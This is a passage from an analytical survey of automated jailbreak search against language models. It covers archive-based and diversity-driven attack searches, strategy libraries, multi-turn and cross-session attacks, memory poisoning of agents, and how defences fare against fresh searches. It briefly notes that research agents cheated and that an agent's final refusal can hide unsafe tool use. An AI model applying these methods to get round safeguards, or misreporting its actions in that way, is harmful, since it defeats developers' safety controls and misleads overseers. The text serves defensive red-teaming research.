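At each step, the program picks a stored prompt and a different cell, usually one whose current prompt is weak. An attacker model rewrites the prompt to suit the new cell. A judge compares the target's responses to the rewritten prompt and to the one already in that cell, and the program keeps the more effective prompt. For example, a story that gets a pancake recipe from the cookery assistant might also get a forbidden waffle recipe after a small change.

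After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the 100 stored prompts worked on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Samvelyan and colleagues also tested a version that ignored the stored prompts and another that revised prompts only within their own cells. Both did worse, so moving prompts between cells seems to help.

The search could choose any request within a category, so the 92% figure does not mean that it could obtain 92% of the answers an attacker might want. In another test, *Rainbow Teaming* fixed 100 harmful tasks in advance and compared its search with PAIR, using the same attacker model for both. The search succeeded on 41 tasks and PAIR on 11 according to one judge, and on 7 and 1 according to a stricter judge. The search did better according to both judges, but it isn't clear that the two methods had equal budgets.

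Prompts in different cells can also be very similar. The program normally discards a new prompt that closely resembles the one it came from. Without this rule, the success rate rose to 99%, but the search reused much the same text in many cells. *RainbowPlus* (2025) notes that storing only one prompt per cell also limits diversity.

Attackers can also search for varied prompts without using a grid. In *Diversity Helps Jailbreak Large Language Models*, Zhao, Ben-Levi and colleagues (2024) told an attacker model to make each new prompt as different as possible from its earlier attempts, then to try a few close variations of it. On 200 HarmBench requests to Llama 2 7B, this succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 29% for PAIR and 20% for TAP. It needed an average of 46 calls to the attacker, judge and target combined, while PAIR needed 229.

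Zhao and colleagues attribute the result to the shape of the search objective. In their analysis of TAP, the judge's score often jumped in one step from 1, a harmless response, to 10, a full success. When this happens, the scores give little guidance, as with the yes-or-no judge in the toy search, so it makes sense to search elsewhere.

The comparison overstates the effect of variety alone, because the attacker model also received examples of strong prompts and detailed advice on disguising requests. The judge that decided when to stop the search also produced the success rates. It checked whether the response answered the rewritten prompt, which might no longer have asked for the same thing as the original request.

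### A generator that follows a taxonomy

*JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from *Paper2Skill*, used a taxonomy to write the starting prompts. It fine-tuned a model on about 100,000 labelled attacks to write a prompt for any chosen combination of harm, subject area and attack type. A second stage then improved each prompt by adjusting its embeddings on a white-box model and converting the result back into text.

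On Qwen2.5-14B, the generated prompts succeeded 18.3% of the time before the second stage and 64.5% after it. The search therefore produced most of the successes, while the taxonomy spread the attacks over many combinations. In a matched comparison, the researchers changed one term in the search goal to favour prompts whose score was stable under small changes. This raised the success rate by about five percentage points, or about nine more successes out of the 169 attacks in each test.

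An alternative goal favoured prompts whose score was sensitive to small changes. These prompts did slightly worse on the model used for the search but transferred better to every other model. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, they succeeded 25.5% of the time, compared with 16.1% for prompts with stable scores.

*JailBound* presents its method as a way to extend testing to new combinations of threats, but its experiment does not fully test this. It kept individual prompts, not whole combinations, out of the training data, and deliberately allowed similar prompts in both the training and test sets. A stronger test would train the generator on stories about pancakes and coded requests for waffles, then check whether it could write a coded request for pancakes.

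### Drawing strategies out of a search

*AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested the third suggestion most directly. Its method has little in common with the earlier AutoDAN. An attacker model tries many prompts, and a judge scores each response. When one prompt scores higher than another, another model describes what changed and stores the description as a strategy. If the target later gives a response similar to an earlier one, the program looks up the strategies that helped that time.

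With Llama 3 70B as the attacker, this succeeded on an average of 57.7% of HarmBench requests across eight models. *Rainbow Teaming* reached 33.1% and TAP 26.0% with the same total number of iterations. The paper's headline improvement of 74.3% is the relative gain over *Rainbow Teaming*, a difference of about 25 percentage points.

The method had already learned from the same HarmBench requests before this test. On requests from other datasets, the success rate fell by less than 4%, so the strategies seem to generalise to new requests. Evidence that they generalise to new models is weaker. With a library learned on Llama 2 7B and no further learning, the method succeeded on 48% of requests to Gemini Pro. But in the same study, PAIR reached 43% and TAP 57% on that model without a library. The attacker models differed, and only a run with an empty library could show how much the strategies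 added.

It is also unclear how new the strategies are. One example in the paper combines an expert's endorsement with testimonials from satisfied users, which Lin and colleagues would probably classify with the persuasion attacks under generalization glide. A program can learn a useful strategy and give it a new name without finding a new kind of weakness. People could test this by sorting the whole library into the survey's 12 subclasses and checking whether any strategies don't fit.

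The library also supports the second suggestion. When Liu and colleagues added seven strategies from published papers, the success rate rose from 88.5% to 93.4% on GPT-4 Turbo and from 34.3% to 39.4% on Llama 2 7B. But on Claude 2 and Claude 2.1, *AutoDAN-Turbo* succeeded no more than 3% of the time, slightly less often than PAIR.

*Paper2Skill* builds a library by turning research papers into standard descriptions of attacks. For six methods, the average success rate was 72.65%, compared with 72.86% in the original papers. Individual methods ranged from 34 points below their published rate to 37.5 points above it, so the close averages are a poor guide to any one method. The system also prepares all its messages in advance, so it can store an attack's disguise but needs extra software to run a search that reacts to responses.

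### Collections, conversations and agents

The three suggestions have held up fairly well, but the framework did not predict some of the most important developments. One is that a search may need to score a whole collection of prompts. Suppose ten prompts all get a pancake recipe with the same story, while only six of another ten succeed, but each of those six uses a different trick. A goal that rates prompts one at a time gives the first set a higher score, although the developer would learn more from the second. Lin and colleagues complain that searches lack diversity, and one method in their table, EEE, penalises similar prompts, but their definition of a search goal still concerns a single prompt.

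Conversations change the state space more fundamentally. If a tester can choose from 16 messages and sends three in a row, there are $16^3=4{,}096$ possible sequences. Now suppose that the assistant either refuses or answers after each message, and the tester chooses the next message accordingly. A complete plan needs one choice for the first turn, two for the second and four for the third:

$$16^{1+2+4}=16^7\approx 268\text{ million}$$

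The attacker is no longer looking for a text but for a rule that determines what to write after each response.

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) formally describe such attacks in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", a type of survey). In their account, the attacker keeps a current strategy, a record of every conversation, and any information shared between conversations. They distinguish attacks that escalate gradually, revise their strategy, explore several linked conversations, or split a request across separate sessions, though one attack can do several of these.

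A larger space does not necessarily make the search harder, because each response gives the attacker information and becomes part of the context for the next message. In experiments on the first two kinds of attack, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues found that organising the request carefully across turns mattered more than using a longer context or more queries. They analysed linked conversations and split sessions but did not test them experimentally.

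Attacks split across sessions are especially hard for a filter to detect. A tester could ask in one session how much flour thickens a batter, in another how hot a pan should be, and in a third when to turn a flat cake. Each question is permitted, and the tester assembles the pancake recipe afterwards. To detect this, a filter would have to connect the three sessions. Connecting them may be impossible if the tester uses separate accounts, and it requires the company to monitor ordinary users more closely.

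Agents also take input from tools, stored memories and other agents. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 116 attacks and 63 defences and treat each of these channels as a possible route for an attack. An attack through memory can take effect days later. For example, a false note saying that a user is exempt from the recipe rules might enter the assistant's memory on Monday and influence an answer on Friday.

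An agent's final response is also no longer enough to show whether an attack worked. The cookery assistant might refuse to provide a pancake recipe after emailing one. Mia and colleagues tested defences on two small open models and found that a low attack success rate for final responses could hide unsafe plans, memories and tool use. The search goal and the judge therefore both have to cover everything the agent does.

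### Testing defences against a fresh search

Testing a defence only on stored prompts can make it look much stronger than it is. In a follow-up experiment in *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to refuse 1,200 prompts from their searches. The attack success rate on 300 similar held-out prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%, but when they ran the search again on the trained model, the rate still reached 39%.

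*Claudini* argues that automated research by AI agents should be the minimum test for any new defence. This is a reasonable standard for open models, where attackers can run such searches themselves. But a defence that survives has only resisted one search with one budget, and the agents' cheating shows that somebody must check what the search did.

### Raising the cost of each attempt

A company can also make attempts more expensive, for example by limiting how often people can send requests or by closing suspicious accounts. The power law for repeated attempts gives a rough idea of how much this helps. If an attacker has a budget $B$ and each attempt costs $c$, they can make $n=B/c$ attempts. When failures fall in proportion to $n^{-b}$:

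$$\text{share of requests that never succeed}\;\propto\;\left(\frac{c}{B}\right)^{b}$$

Making each attempt ten times as expensive multiplies this share by $10^b$. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted exponents between about 0.26 and 0.49 to commercial models, which gives a multiplier between 1.8 and 3.1. An attacker who failed on 10% of requests would then fail on 18% to 31%. This improvement is useful but small for a tenfold increase in cost.

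The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, and a better search can cancel the increase. On Llama 2 7B, the method by Zhao and colleagues needed about a fifth as many calls as PAIR. Attackers can also run most of the search on an open model, where the company's limits do not apply, and send only the finished prompts. A strategy library lets them reuse the results of one search in many later attacks. Strict limits also inconvenience legitimate customers who send many requests.

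### Covering abilities instead of known prompts

If attacks exploit general abilities, developers should train models to refuse attacks that use those abilities, not just prompts the models have already seen. *Rainbow Teaming* offers some support for this. After a model was trained on the paper's varied prompts, the success rate of the PAIR attack against it fell from 14% to zero, even though none of the prompts came from PAIR. The model's scores for general ability and helpfulness barely changed, but neither directly measures how often it refuses harmless requests.

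Coverage in one area may not carry over to another, or may even make the other area worse, as happened with training on unfinished harmful text. Developers also need to know which abilities to cover, and the classes in the survey are too inconsistent to serve as a complete checklist. The 300 prompts that Samvelyan and colleagues held back came from the same grid as the training prompts, so they could not reveal a weakness outside it.

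A better test would leave a whole ability out of the training. A developer could train the cookery assistant to refuse pancake requests in stories, foreign languages and structured formats, without including any coded requests. Attackers would then search only for coded requests. If the assistant resisted them as well as one trained on coded requests, its refusals would have generalised to the omitted ability.
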